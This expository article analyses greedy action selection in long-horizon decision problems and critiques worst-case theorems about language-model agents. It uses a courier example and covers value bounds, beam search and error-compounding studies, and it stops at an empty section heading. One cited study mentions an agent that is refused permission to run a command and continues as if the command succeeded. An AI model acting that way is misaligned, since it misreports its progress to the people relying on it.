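# Greedy action selection and its worst-case losses in long-horizon decision problems

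## Sequential decisions, local scores and greedy choice

In a sequential decision problem, an agent makes several choices in a row, and each choice affects both its immediate reward and what it can do next. Examples include driving across a city, playing chess and repairing a large computer program. A greedy agent scores every available action, takes the one with the highest score, and repeats the process from its new situation. This takes little computation and often works well, but it can also go badly wrong, because the action that looks best now may rule out something much better later.

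The mathematics of sequential decision problems dates largely from the 1950s. Much of the recent interest comes from language-model agents, which act in an environment over many steps, for example by calling tools or typing commands. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that these agents in effect choose greedily when they reason step by step, and that this is why they cope with short tasks but fail at long ones. Judging that claim requires separating the greedy rule, which only picks the action with the highest score, from the score itself, which may or may not reflect what happens later.

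### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose a courier reaches a fork with time to drive three more legs. Road A earns the courier 5 on the first leg and nothing on the other two. Road B earns 1, then 4, then 6. The courier knows all of this in advance.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as "at the fork" or "one leg down road B". It has to include everything about the past that matters for the future, so if the van could run out of fuel, the state would also include the fuel level. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. There are two actions at the fork and only one after it, driving on. The *transition* is the rule that gives the next state. It is deterministic if the state and action fully determine the next state. For example, turning onto road B always puts the van on road B. If the road were icy and the van might slide into a ditch instead, the transition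 would be random.

A *reward* is the number the agent receives for a single action, such as the 5 for the first leg of road A. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one episode, which is one run from start to finish. Road B has a return of 11. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in an episode. Here it is 3, counting the two at which the courier can only drive on. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. An example is "Take the road with the larger first-leg reward", which gives the courier a return of 5. The *suboptimality gap* is the best possible return minus the policy's return, here 11 − 5 = 6.

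The gap is measured in the given rewards, which may be badly chosen. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and might find a way to capture them while losing the game. Such a program could have a gap of zero and still lose, and better planning would not help it.

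The horizon can change which action is best. If the courier's shift ended after one leg, road A would be better, with 5 against B's 1. After two legs the roads are tied at 5 each, and B is ahead only after the third. Because the best action at the same place can depend on how many decisions remain, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives a finite-horizon problem a separate decision rule for each step.

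Many problems have no natural last step. For these, the usual method is a *discount factor*, γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.9, road B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 6 = 9.46, well above road A's 5. With γ = 0.5, road B is worth only 4.5, less than road A. The two roads are worth the same at about γ = 0.55. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the textbook chapter calls an agent with that objective "myopic".

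A low discount factor and a greedy choice can lead to the same action for different reasons. Someone who values money half as much for each leg of delay is right to take road A, and has a gap of zero by that standard. Taking road A because 5 is more than 1 is a mistake for someone who wants the full 11. The remaining two-road calculations use no discounting.

### Working backwards from the end

Adding up each road solves the fork easily, but this gets harder in a problem with many forks because the number of routes multiplies at each one. To address this difficulty, Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, proposed that a rule giving the next decision from the current state is enough, without working out the whole sequence in advance.

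Bellman based dynamic programming on what he called the principle of optimality: in an optimal plan, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. A courier who has turned onto road B, for example, no longer needs to consider road A. The best plan from a state therefore consists of a first action followed by the best plan from the next state, and one can compute it by working backward from the end.

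Two quantities carry the calculation. The *optimal state value*, V*(s), is the best return obtainable from state s. The *optimal action value*, Q*(s, a), is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If r(s, a) is the reward for the action and T(s, a) is the state it leads to, then in a deterministic problem

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(T(s, a)), and V*(s) is the highest Q*(s, a) over the actions available in s.

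At the end of either road there is nothing left to earn, so the value there is 0. One leg before the end of road B the only action pays 6, so that state is worth 6. One leg earlier the value is 4 + 6 = 10. Both intermediate states on road A are worth 0, since the courier has already banked the 5 by then. That leaves the fork:

- Q*(fork, A) = 5 + 0 = 5
- Q*(fork, B) = 1 + 10 = 11
- V*(fork) = 11

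A *value backup* passes the value of later states back to the actions that lead to them. This allows the choice at the fork to take the 4 and the 6 into account, two and three legs before they are added to the journey's total.

The backward calculation can require far fewer evaluations than comparing every sequence of actions. A process with 20 stages and 10 possible actions at each has 10^20 sequences. If the process has only 1,000 possible states, the backward calculation evaluates each action in each state at each stage, which makes 200,000 evaluations.

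The greedy policy that takes the action with the highest Q* in every state is optimal, even though it does no further planning. The proof also works backwards. At the last decision, Q* is just the final reward, so the action with the highest Q* is best. For an earlier step, suppose the greedy policy earns the full V* from every state it might reach next. It takes the action with the highest Q*, collects the reward, and then earns the V* of the next state. These two amounts add up to the highest Q* in the present state, which is V* by definition. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start. If two actions tie for the highest Q*, either will do.

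So the rule "take the highest number" (argmax) is not itself the fault. A courier who compares 5 with 11 chooses just as greedily as one who compares 5 with 1. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* makes the same point about V*, which already accounts for the rewards of all later behaviour, so a one-step search finds the best long-term action. With Q*, the agent needs neither that search nor any knowledge of where its actions lead.

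Q* is hard to compute in large problems. The backward calculation has to visit every state, and backgammon has about 10^20 of them. The textbook chapter estimates that solving backgammon this way would take thousands of years on the fastest computers available when it was written, even though the game's rules and odds are completely known. Agents in large problems therefore rank their actions by a substitute for Q*.

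### Three kinds of local score

A *local score* is any number that an agent attaches to each action in a state and uses to rank them. The term covers very different things, and results about one kind often fail for another. At the fork they might look like this, with invented figures in the last two rows:

| Local score | Road A | Road B | Greedy choice | Return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 5 | 1 | A | 5 | 6 |
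| Arbitrary score (familiarity of the road's name, out of 10) | 8 | 3 | A | 5 | 6 |
| Estimate of long-run value | 6 | 9 | B | 11 | 0 |

The immediate reward is the first term of Q*. It leaves out the second term, the value of the next state. This omission is often harmless. If actions affect only the present reward and not later states, maximising each reward separately also maximises the total. Greedy choice on immediate reward fails when later rewards differ between actions by enough to reverse the ranking, as they do at the fork.

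An arbitrary score need not be related to reward. Wang, Wu and colleagues define a score for every state-action pair and explicitly do not assume that it estimates Q* or includes any future return. Their intended example is something like the plausibility a language model assigns to a next step. Such a score may be a good guide in practice, but because nothing ties it to the rewards, one can construct an environment in which greedy choice collects no reward even though a large return was available. Their paper defines the greedy policy by immediate reward but states its proofs for an arbitrary score, so readers have to check which of the two a given claim concerns.

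The estimates in the last row are inaccurate for both roads, whose true values are 5 and 11, but their order is correct, so the courier still chooses the better road. Larger errors can cause a loss, and there are bounds on its size.

An estimate of long-run value also depends on what it assumes about later behaviour. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with an agent on a grid of 25 squares, where γ is 0.9 and bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. One special square gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a square at the edge. For an agent that moves at random, the special square has a value of only 8.8, less than the immediate reward, because the agent is likely to bump into the edge afterwards. For an agent that acts optimally, its value is 24.4. Both figures are correct long-run values, but only the second is V*. An accurate estimate of what a poor agent would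 earn can still rank actions in the wrong order for a competent one.

A choice is *myopic* when it is based on a score that omits important later consequences. Road A is a *myopic trap* because it ranks high on the local score but leads to much worse prospects than the alternative.

### Slips and missing information

An agent can also fail a long task without being myopic, most simply by making occasional mistakes. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. With a 99% chance of success per step, an agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance, it completes them about 90% of the time.

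Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this kind of failure with a task that involves no planning. They gave language models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task offered no choice between actions, so short-sighted choices could not explain the errors. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn. But when Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main experiment, answered without writing out its reasoning, its chance of having the correct total fell below 50% within 15 turns.

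Part of the reason is that the error rate did not stay constant. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later turns. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect and could carry out far longer tasks.

Slips and myopia have different remedies. A courier who prefers road B but misreads the sign one time in twenty loses 0.3 per trip on average, and better eyesight would fix this. If the courier instead ranks the roads by their first payment, they lose 6 on every trip, however carefully they drive. Myopia can occur in a problem with only two decisions.

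Missing information is a separate problem. If the courier has never heard about the later payments on road B and has no reason to expect any, road A is a sensible choice, and the courier needs better information. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give examples from language-model agents in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*. One agent keeps writing database queries with old column names after the columns have changed. Another runs a command, is refused permission, and carries on as though the command had worked. They class these separately from planning errors, such as deleting a backup before the data has finished copying. The backup case looks more like myopia, but the label alone doesn't prove that the agent ignored the consequences. It might have wrongly believed that the copy was complete. Wang, Bai and colleagues therefore allow a single failed run to have several labels.

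*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,518 runs by language-model agents in software engineering, computer use and science. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. The p^t formula assumes independent errors, so it describes these agents poorly. But the clustering of errors doesn't show what caused the first one, because an agent that slipped once and built on the result would leave a similar record to one that chose a tempting but wrong action early on.

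Their breakdown by type helps a little. Of the 6,967 mistakes they classified, 45.1% were faulty actions, such as invalid commands, and 24.0% were planning faults. Only about a third of the faulty actions were new errors, and the rest followed from something earlier. In runs that went wrong, the first mistake was a reasoning or planning error in 46% of cases. They used a language model to classify the mistakes, and a second model agreed with it only moderately well. Even if the labels are correct, the 46% doesn't estimate how often agents choose short-sightedly, because "planning error" is a wider category than myopia.

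Testing for myopia itself requires ruling out other explanations. Wang, Wu and colleagues do much of this by using deterministic environments in which the agent can see the state, the available actions, where each action leads, and the signal that scores it. Their diagnostic experiments also keep the language model and scoring signal fixed and change only the method of choosing actions, so any difference in results must come from the method.

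## How a fixed score can be made to earn nothing

Suppose the courier ranks roads by how familiar their names sound. Someone who knows these scores and can decide what each road pays can make the courier earn nothing by finding a fork where the scores differ and putting all the money on the lower-scoring road. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind, Proposition 3.1 of *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. The paper concludes from this theorem and its experiments that "planning capability cannot be reduced to step-wise reasoning". The theorem is correct on one reading of its wording, but it supports a much narrower conclusion.

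### The construction

Wang, Wu and colleagues take an arbitrary local score û ("u-hat") and assume only that it ranks one action, a, above another action, b, in some state s. They prove that for any horizon H of at least 2 and any positive number M, there is a deterministic environment in which the greedy policy on û has a return of 0 and the best policy has a return of at least M.

The episode starts in state s. Action a leads to one new state and action b to another. In each of these states, only one action is available, and it leads to a final state where the agent stays until H decisions have passed. The agent receives a reward of M for the step right after b, and every other reward is zero.

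Suppose M is 100 and the scores are 8 and 3, the familiarity scores of roads A and B:

| First action | Score | First reward | Second reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The greedy policy takes a because 8 is greater than 3, and it earns nothing, so the gap is 100. If M were a million, the scores and the choice would be the same, but the gap would be a million. This is why the paper calls the greedy policy "arbitrarily suboptimal".

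The proof assumes little about the score. If state s offers other actions besides a and b, and one of them has the highest score, the proof still works if every action except b leads to nothing. The proposition does not cover a score that gives all actions the same number, but if the policy breaks ties in a fixed way, the 100 can be placed after an action it does not choose. The argument requires only that the policy's choice in s is fixed before the 100 is placed, so a courier who keeps no scores and always turns left loses in the same way. A courier who tosses a coin between a and b earns 50 on average, whichever one leads to the 100.

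The proof also works without the delay. If b gave its reward of 100 immediately, a policy that ranks actions by û would still take a, so a single decision would be enough for the proof. A score unrelated to reward can rank actions wrongly whether the reward is immediate or delayed. Proposition 3.1 therefore doesn't show that ignoring the future causes the loss.

The construction also doesn't show that the loss gets worse in longer tasks. For a horizon of 50, it has the same two steps followed by 48 in which nothing happens. The paper's evidence about longer tasks comes from its experiments.

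### Which comes first, the score or the environment

Two statements about greedy choice are both true:

- For every fixed score that ranks one action above another in some state, there is an environment in which greedy choice on that score earns nothing and another policy earns M.
- For every deterministic environment with a finite horizon, there is a score on which greedy choice is optimal, namely Q*.

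Every fixed score has some environment where acting greedily on it earns nothing. This is compatible with every environment having some score, such as Q*, for which the greedy policy is optimal, because the score that works can depend on the environment. In the environment above, Q* is 0 for a and 100 for b, so a greedy policy on Q* takes b and earns the full 100.

If the reward of 100 comes after a instead of b, the familiarity scores (8 for a, 3 for b) lead to the best choice. The Q* values from the original environment (0 for a, 100 for b) now lead the greedy policy to b, where it earns nothing. So Proposition 3.1 applies even to a score that was once Q*, if someone holds it fixed and then changes the rewards. The two environments have the same states, actions and transitions, but their Q* functions differ, and no single ranking of a and b is right in both.

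No environment makes greedy choice fail on every score, because greedy choice on that environment's Q* is optimal. The proposition therefore supports the paper's conclusion only if "step-wise reasoning" is read narrowly. If the phrase means ranking actions by a score fixed without regard to the rewards, the conclusion follows, but it is close to a truism, because a rule with no information about the rewards can't reliably find them. If the phrase covers any procedure that scores the actions available now and takes the best, the conclusion is false, since greedy choice on Q* is such a procedure.

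Q* does have planning built in. The courier's 11 for road B came from working backwards through the later legs, so the planning was done earlier. Wang, Wu and colleagues accept something similar about reinforcement learning, which they describe as planning done in advance and stored in the model's parameters. But if a score can store the results of planning, seeing an agent pick the highest-scoring action at each step does not show that it is ignoring the future. That depends on what its scores reflect, which the proposition can't establish for any particular language model.

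Another difficulty in applying the proof to language models is that it fixes the ranking of a and b before placing the reward. A language model usually reads a description of its task. If the description includes the payments, moving the 100 from b to a changes the text, which may change the model's ranking. The proof still applies when the description leaves out the payments or the model's ranking doesn't depend on them.

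### What "consistent with" could mean

In the proposition, the environment must be "consistent with" the score û, but the paper never defines this phrase. On the weakest reading, the environment only has to contain the state s and the actions a and b, so that the score can rank the actions there. The proof works on this reading, but the phrase then adds almost nothing to the proposition.

The environment in the proof doesn't fit the stronger reading that the rewards match the score, since û ranks a above b while both give a reward of 0 on the first step. That reading would be natural, because the paper defines the greedy policy by immediate reward. But if the rewards had to equal the score everywhere, the proposition would be false for many scores. For example, with a score that never exceeds 1, no policy could earn more than 50 in 50 steps, so M could not be 1,000.

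The phrase could also mean that the score ranks actions by their true long-run value. Greedy choice would then be optimal, so the proposition would be false for every score. The proposition matches its proof only under the weakest reading.

### A version for immediate reward

In the proof's environment, actions a and b both give an immediate reward of 0, so a policy that ranks actions by immediate reward, as the paper defines it, ranks them equally. It might take a, or it might take b and earn the full 100. The proof therefore shows that this policy fails only if we add a rule that breaks the tie in favour of a.

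A small change repairs this. Let a pay 1, and let the forced step that follows take the 1 back:

| First action | First reward | Second reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A policy that is greedy on immediate reward now compares 1 with 0, takes a, and ends with a total reward of 0. The 1 could be any positive amount, and the 100 could be any M. As before, adding steps with no reward extends the example to longer horizons.

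In the repaired version, the loss comes from short-sightedness. The score is the immediate reward, so it is accurate about the first step but leaves out the value of the next state, which is −1 after a and 100 after b. The loss now depends on the delay, because a would be the right choice if there were only one decision. The score also changes with the rewards, so the result doesn't depend on holding an uninformed score fixed. However, the result covers only this score, and a language model's judgement of the next step may be better or worse than the immediate reward.

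Taking back the 1 is necessary only to make the greedy policy's return exactly zero. If rewards can't be negative, the policy keeps the 1 from a, when it could have earned 100. Its return must be positive, because it chose a for a larger immediate reward than b's, which was at least 0. But M can still be arbitrarily large, so the policy may earn only a tiny fraction of the best return, with no lower limit above zero on that fraction.

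The same device can make the first rewards equal any given scores. With the familiarity scores, a gives a reward of 8 and then −8, and b gives 3 and then 97. The returns are still 0 and 100, but the score now equals the immediate reward in the one state where the agent has a choice.

### How large the loss can be

The gap in Proposition 3.1 has no upper limit only because the rewards have none. If every reward lies between 0 and some maximum R, the return over H decisions lies between 0 and H × R, so no policy can have a gap above H × R. With 50 decisions and a maximum reward of 1, the gap is at most 50.

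Over 50 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, choosing actions by an arbitrary score can lose all 50. This happens if the score ranks action a above action b, but b starts a run of 50 rewards of 1 and a leads to no reward. Greedy choice on immediate reward can lose at most 49, because its first reward is at least as large as the optimal policy's, so it can only fall behind over the remaining 49 steps. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, two returns can differ by as much as 100.

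The size of M is therefore a poor measure of how bad the decision was. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the gap by ten without changing the agent's behavior. The fraction of the best return lost is more informative, and in the original construction the greedy policy loses 100% whether M is 1 or a million. For bounded rewards, another useful measure is how the largest possible gap grows with the horizon, which the same paper uses to state its later result on limited lookahead.

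### Keeping several plans at once

*Beam search* keeps several partial plans instead of settling on one, as a courier unsure of the best road might keep several routes in mind. At each step it extends every partial plan by one action and keeps the B plans with the highest total scores, where B is the beam width. With B = 1, it is the same as greedy choice.

In Proposition 3.2, Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that no fixed beam width removes the problem. For any beam width B, any horizon of at least 2 and any positive M, they can choose both an environment and a score so that the only optimal plan returns M, but beam search drops it after the first step and earns 0. Proposition 3.1, by contrast, covers every score that ranks one action above another somewhere.

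The first state in their construction has one good action and B + 1 decoys. Each decoy has a score of 1, the good action has a score of 0, and all later scores are 0. One forced step follows each action. It pays M after the good action and nothing after a decoy. With B = 2 and M = 100:

| First action | Score | Reward on the forced step |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decoy 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Decoy 3 | 1 | 0 |
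| Good action | 0 | 100 |

The beam holds two plans, and three decoys score higher than the good action. The search therefore keeps two decoys and drops the good action before it reaches the reward of 100, and it can't recover the dropped plan later.

The construction has one more decoy than necessary, since two would fill this beam. But there must be more first actions than the beam can hold. With B or fewer, the beam keeps them all, so the proposition's claim that it drops the best plan at the first step is false. A beam of width four, for example, keeps all four plans in the table.

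Even a beam wide enough to keep every plan earns nothing if it makes its final choice by the same running total. Each decoy still has a total of 1 and the good plan has 0, so the search picks a decoy. If it compares the plans' actual returns instead, it picks the good plan and earns the 100.

Beam search on actual rewards produces the same tie as before, because every action in the construction has a reward of 0 on the first step. Giving each decoy a reward of 1 on the first step and −1 on the second breaks the tie, as before. A beam of two then keeps two decoys and ends with a total reward of 0. A beam of four keeps every plan, compares totals of 0, 0, 0 and 100 after the second step, and chooses correctly. Extra width therefore helps here when the score is the real reward, but not when the score stays wrong to the end.

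When each state offers only a few actions, the trap has to lie deeper. With two actions per state, there are 8 partial plans after three steps and 16 after four, so a beam of width 8, the default in the paper's experiments, doesn't have to drop any until the fourth step. In any finite problem, a wide enough beam holds every possible plan and finds the best one if it compares actual returns at the end, but two actions per state and 50 steps give about 10^15 plans. As in Proposition 3.1, the environment has to be chosen after the width, because every width fails in some environment but no finite environment defeats all widths.

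The right score would also fix beam search, but that score isn't quite Q*. Suppose action x gives a reward of 11 and then nothing, while action y gives nothing and then a reward of 10. A greedy algorithm using Q* compares 11 with 10 and correctly chooses x. But a beam search of width two adds up the Q* values along each plan, so it scores x at 11 + 0 = 11 and y at 10 + 10 = 20. It chooses y, the worse plan, because it counts y's later reward twice.

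Subtracting V* from Q* fixes this. An optimal action then scores 0, and any other action scores minus the value it gives up. At the courier's original fork, road A would score −6 and road B would score 0. An optimal plan's total is always 0, and every worse plan's total eventually becomes negative, so even a beam of width one finds an optimal plan with this score.

### From the worst case to typical environments

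A proof that a bad environment exists doesn't establish how common such environments are. Suppose a score ranks the right action highest at 99% of the forks in some kind of work, and the right action always leads to a reward of 100 and the wrong one to nothing. Greedy choice then earns 99 per fork on average. Proposition 3.1 applies equally to that score and to one that is right 1% of the time, so it can't be used to compare them.

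This problem is familiar from other worst-case results in computer science. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives the example of a cache, a small fast memory that holds k blocks of data. When a program requests a block that isn't in the cache, a rule determines which block to remove to make room. For any deterministic rule, there is a sequence in which every request misses, while a rule with access to future requests would miss at most one request in k. As in Proposition 3.1, the construction starts from a fixed rule. Each new request is then for the block that the rule has just removed.

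In practice, discarding the cached block that has gone unused the longest works well, because programs tend to return to data they used recently. In the worst-case result, this rule does no better than any other. Roughgarden calls the assumption behind such results a "Murphy's Law" model, in which an adversary picks the problem after seeing the method, and considers it "rather paranoid" outside security.

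The assumption is reasonable for security, though, because an opponent who knows which actions look plausible to an agent could build the decoys on purpose. The worst-case result also means that nobody can guarantee greedy choice will do well in every environment without assuming something about the environments or the accuracy of the score.

In the travelling salesman problem, a greedy method's worst case can be far worse than its ordinary results. The goal is a short round trip through a set of cities, and the greedy method always goes to the nearest unvisited city. *k-RNN* (2018) notes that for every number of cities, there are some maps on which this method does very badly. But versions that repeat the greedy tour from different starting points gave reasonable results on every map tested.

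For sequential decisions more generally, some of the best evidence comes from Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They listed every state in 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks (Atari games, other video games and small grid puzzles) to calculate exact values. They then scored each action by the average return from taking it and acting at random afterwards. Although this score is a crude estimate of long-run value, choosing greedily by it was optimal in 104 of the environments. Choosing greedily by immediate reward alone was rarely enough.

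In the first 50 decisions of the Atari game Freeway, an agent that looked only at upcoming rewards would have to add them up over 44 steps to be sure of choosing optimally. With the random-play score, it could choose optimally by taking the highest-scoring action each time.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any learning algorithm, there is a deterministic environment in which it has to try about half of all possible action sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one. For a problem the size of the Freeway example, that worst case comes to about 10^25 steps, but two standard learning algorithms each solved the game in under 1.5 million.

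These environments are not a random sample of decision problems. The researchers cut them off after 10 to 200 decisions to keep the number of states manageable, and left out any in which every sequence of actions earned the same total. In 51 of the 155 environments, the random-play score could still lead to a suboptimal choice. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), added randomness to the same 155 environments. Greedy choice still worked in many of them, though sometimes only after a few value backups had improved the score. Neither study measures how often a language-model agent encounters a trap when it repairs software or searches the web.

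## How much is lost when the score estimates long-run value

If the score estimates long-run value, the size of its error limits the loss. Proposition 3.1 gives no such limit because its score need not be related to the rewards. In the early 1990s, reinforcement-learning researchers were replacing exact tables of values with approximations such as neural networks, and they worried that small errors might lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that they can't, by tightening a result from a 1987 textbook by Bertsekas.

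### The bound and its proof

The theorem is about problems with no last step, a finite number of states and actions, and a discount factor γ. The agent has an estimate V̂(s) ("V-hat") of the value of each state, and V̂(s) is never more than e away from V*(s). In each state the agent takes the action with the highest r(s, a) + γV̂(T(s, a)), the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Singh and Yee prove that from any starting state, this policy's discounted return falls short of the best possible by at most

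2γe / (1 − γ).

Let z be the state where the greedy policy loses most, and let L be its loss there. Suppose the best action in z is a, which leads to state x, while the greedy policy takes b, which leads to state y.

1. The policy chose b, so b's score is at least as high as a's: r(z, a) + γV̂(x) ≤ r(z, b) + γV̂(y).
2. At worst, V̂(x) is too low by e and V̂(y) is too high by e. Putting in the true values therefore gives r(z, a) + γV*(x) ≤ r(z, b) + γV*(y) + 2γe. The two sums of reward and value are Q*(z, a) and Q*(z, b), so choosing b instead of a costs at most 2γe, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards.
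3. The agent does not act optimally afterwards. It continues from y with the same greedy policy and loses more there, but at most L, because no state has a larger loss. This further loss comes one step later, so it counts for at most γL.
4. Hence L ≤ 2γe + γL, and rearranging gives L ≤ 2γe / (1 − γ).

The factor of 2 arises because the two errors can have opposite signs. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for the same mistake at every later step, since 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ). The same argument works for random transitions, using averages over the possible next states. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extended the analysis to agents that optimize the worst possible outcome instead of the average.

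Some agents estimate action values directly, so they don't need to know the rewards or where actions lead. If Q̂(s, a) is within e of Q*(s, a) for every action in every state, the greedy policy on Q̂ loses at most 2e / (1 − γ). The proof changes only in step 2, where the error now affects the whole score, not just the discounted part, so a wrong choice can lose up to 2e instead of 2γe.

Singh and Yee also cover an agent that uses V̂ but has only approximate rewards. If each reward estimate is off by at most α, the loss is at most (2γe + 2α) / (1 − γ).

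These results hold regardless of where the estimate came from. It could be the output of a trained network or an overseer's approval of each proposed action, as long as its error has a known bound. The results don't show how to make that error small, and Singh and Yee mention informal reports that learning methods of the time often struggled to produce good approximations.

### How good the bounds are

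With γ = 0.99 and e = 1, the greedy policy loses at most 198 if the agent estimates state values and at most 200 if it estimates action values. The bound for state values rises to 298 if the agent also misjudges rewards by up to 0.5. The 1987 bound for state values had no γ in the numerator, so it was 200 instead of Singh and Yee's 198. Their improvement is larger when γ is small, and at γ = 0.5 it halves the bound.

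If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted return can't exceed 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. An error of 1 is only 1% of that range, but it makes both bounds larger than the largest possible loss. The state-value bound becomes informative only when e is below about 0.505.

Both bounds are tight. In the textbook chapter *Contractive Models*, Bertsekas gives an example with two states and no randomness, restated here in rewards with γ = 0.99 and e = 1. In state 1, the agent can stay, for a reward of −1.98 each time, or leave for state 2, where it remains forever, with a reward of 0 for leaving and for every step after that. Leaving at once is best, so both states have a true value of 0. Suppose the agent estimates these values as 1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2. Staying then scores −1.98 + 0.99 = −0.99, and leaving scores 0 − 0.99 = −0.99. If the agent always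 breaks the tie by staying, it receives −1.98 at every step, for a discounted total of −198.

The example also works without a tie. If staying costs 1.97, it scores −0.98, which is higher than the score for leaving, so the agent stays and loses 197. A similar example reaches the limit of 200 for action values. Let staying cost 2, so that Q* is −2 for staying and 0 for leaving, and let both estimates be −1. Bertsekas's example rules out a smaller state-value bound that holds for all problems. Mahajan's lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) describe the state-value bound as quite likely loose, which may be true for typical problems. Looking further ahead before applying the estimate is one way to get a better guarantee.

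Measuring e also requires knowing V*. Singh and Yee get around this with one more value backup. In every state, the agent computes the highest r(s, a) + γV̂(T(s, a)) and compares it with V̂(s). If the largest difference is δ, a 1971 result by Porteus implies that e is at most δ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, e is at most 1, so the loss is at most 198. *Contractive Models* also bounds the loss directly from δ, by 2δ / (1 − γ), which is only 2 for the same figures, so almost all of the 198 comes from bounding e first.

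### Which step loses the return

For an episode with a fixed number of decisions and no discounting, we can calculate exactly how much total reward each choice loses. Suppose an agent in a deterministic environment passes through states s₁ to s_H, takes actions a₁ to a_H and receives rewards r₁ to r_H. It finishes in s_(H+1), where no further reward is available. Each state includes the number of decisions remaining.

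The *step loss* is V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t), the return the agent gives up by choosing a_t. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other.

In a deterministic environment, Q*(s_t, a_t) is r_t + V*(s_(t+1)), so the step loss equals V*(s_t) − V*(s_(t+1)) − r_t. When we add up the step losses, each intermediate V* appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and these cancel. The value at the end is 0. What remains is V*(s₁) minus the sum of the rewards, which is the suboptimality gap:

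gap = the sum, over t = 1 to H, of V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t).

For the courier who takes road A, the calculation looks like this:

| Leg | V* before the choice | Reward | Q* of the action taken | Step loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The whole loss of 6 falls on the first leg, even though that is the only leg where road A pays more. Someone who compared only the running totals would place the mistake on the third leg, where road B's total overtakes road A's but the courier has no choice to make.

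*Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) proves that the same equation holds in random environments if both sides are averages. Terminology varies across papers. In *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025), "suboptimality gap" means the step loss of a single action, not the loss over the whole episode.

If every score is within e of Q*, each step loss is at most 2e, for the reason given in the proof above, so by the equation the gap is at most 2eH. With e = 1 and 50 decisions, the bound is 100. An agent would lose this much if it faced 50 choices between a reward of 2 and a reward of 0, scored both options equally, and broke every tie the wrong way. The discounted bound replaces H with 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 gives the same bound as a horizon of 100.

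This is consistent with Proposition 3.1. In the example with M = 100, the scores were 8 and 3 and the Q* values were 0 and 100. The second score was 97 too low, so the bound 2eH is 2 × 97 × 2 = 388. Raising M to a million raises e to nearly a million. If a score has no known relation to the rewards, e is unknown. The bound therefore can't be used with the kind of plausibility score that Wang, Wu and colleagues have in mind unless someone first converts the score to the units of the reward and checks its accuracy.

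Only the states that the agent visits contribute to the gap, but errors in the scores affect which states it visits. If 20 actions are equally good and their scores contain random errors, the highest score probably belongs to an action whose score is too high. If one road in a thousand is a dead end with a score that is far too high, the average error may be tiny, but a courier who always picks the highest-scoring road will take the dead end whenever it is available.

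### Immediate reward as an estimate of zero

Choosing greedily on immediate reward is the same as setting V̂ to zero everywhere, which leaves only r(s, a) in the score. The error e is then the largest absolute value of V* over all states, so the bound is nearly useless.

If rewards are never negative, a policy can't lose more than V* at its starting state, because its return can't fall below zero. The bound is 2γ / (1 − γ) times the largest V*, so once γ reaches one third, it is at least as large as any possible loss. At γ = 0.99, it is 198 times the largest V*. The bound is informative only with very heavy discounting. At γ = 0.1, for example, the loss is at most about 22% of the largest V*, because later rewards hardly count.

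The courier's fork gives the same result without discounting. The immediate rewards are 5 and 1, while the Q* values are 5 and 11. The largest error, e, is therefore 10, and the bound 2eH is 60, although the courier can lose at most 6.

Setting V̂ to any constant across all states leads to the same choices as setting it to zero, so we can improve the bound by using the constant halfway between the lowest and highest V*. This makes e half the distance between them, and the loss is then at most γ / (1 − γ) times that distance. If all states have the same optimal value, the distance is zero and greedy choice on immediate reward is optimal, which fits the earlier point that it works when actions don't affect what comes later. The bound is still poor when optimal values differ a lot between states. If rewards are never negative and one state is a dead end with a value of 0, the bound is at least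 the highest V* once γ reaches one half, and the loss can't exceed the highest V* under any policy.

### When the best action is far enough ahead

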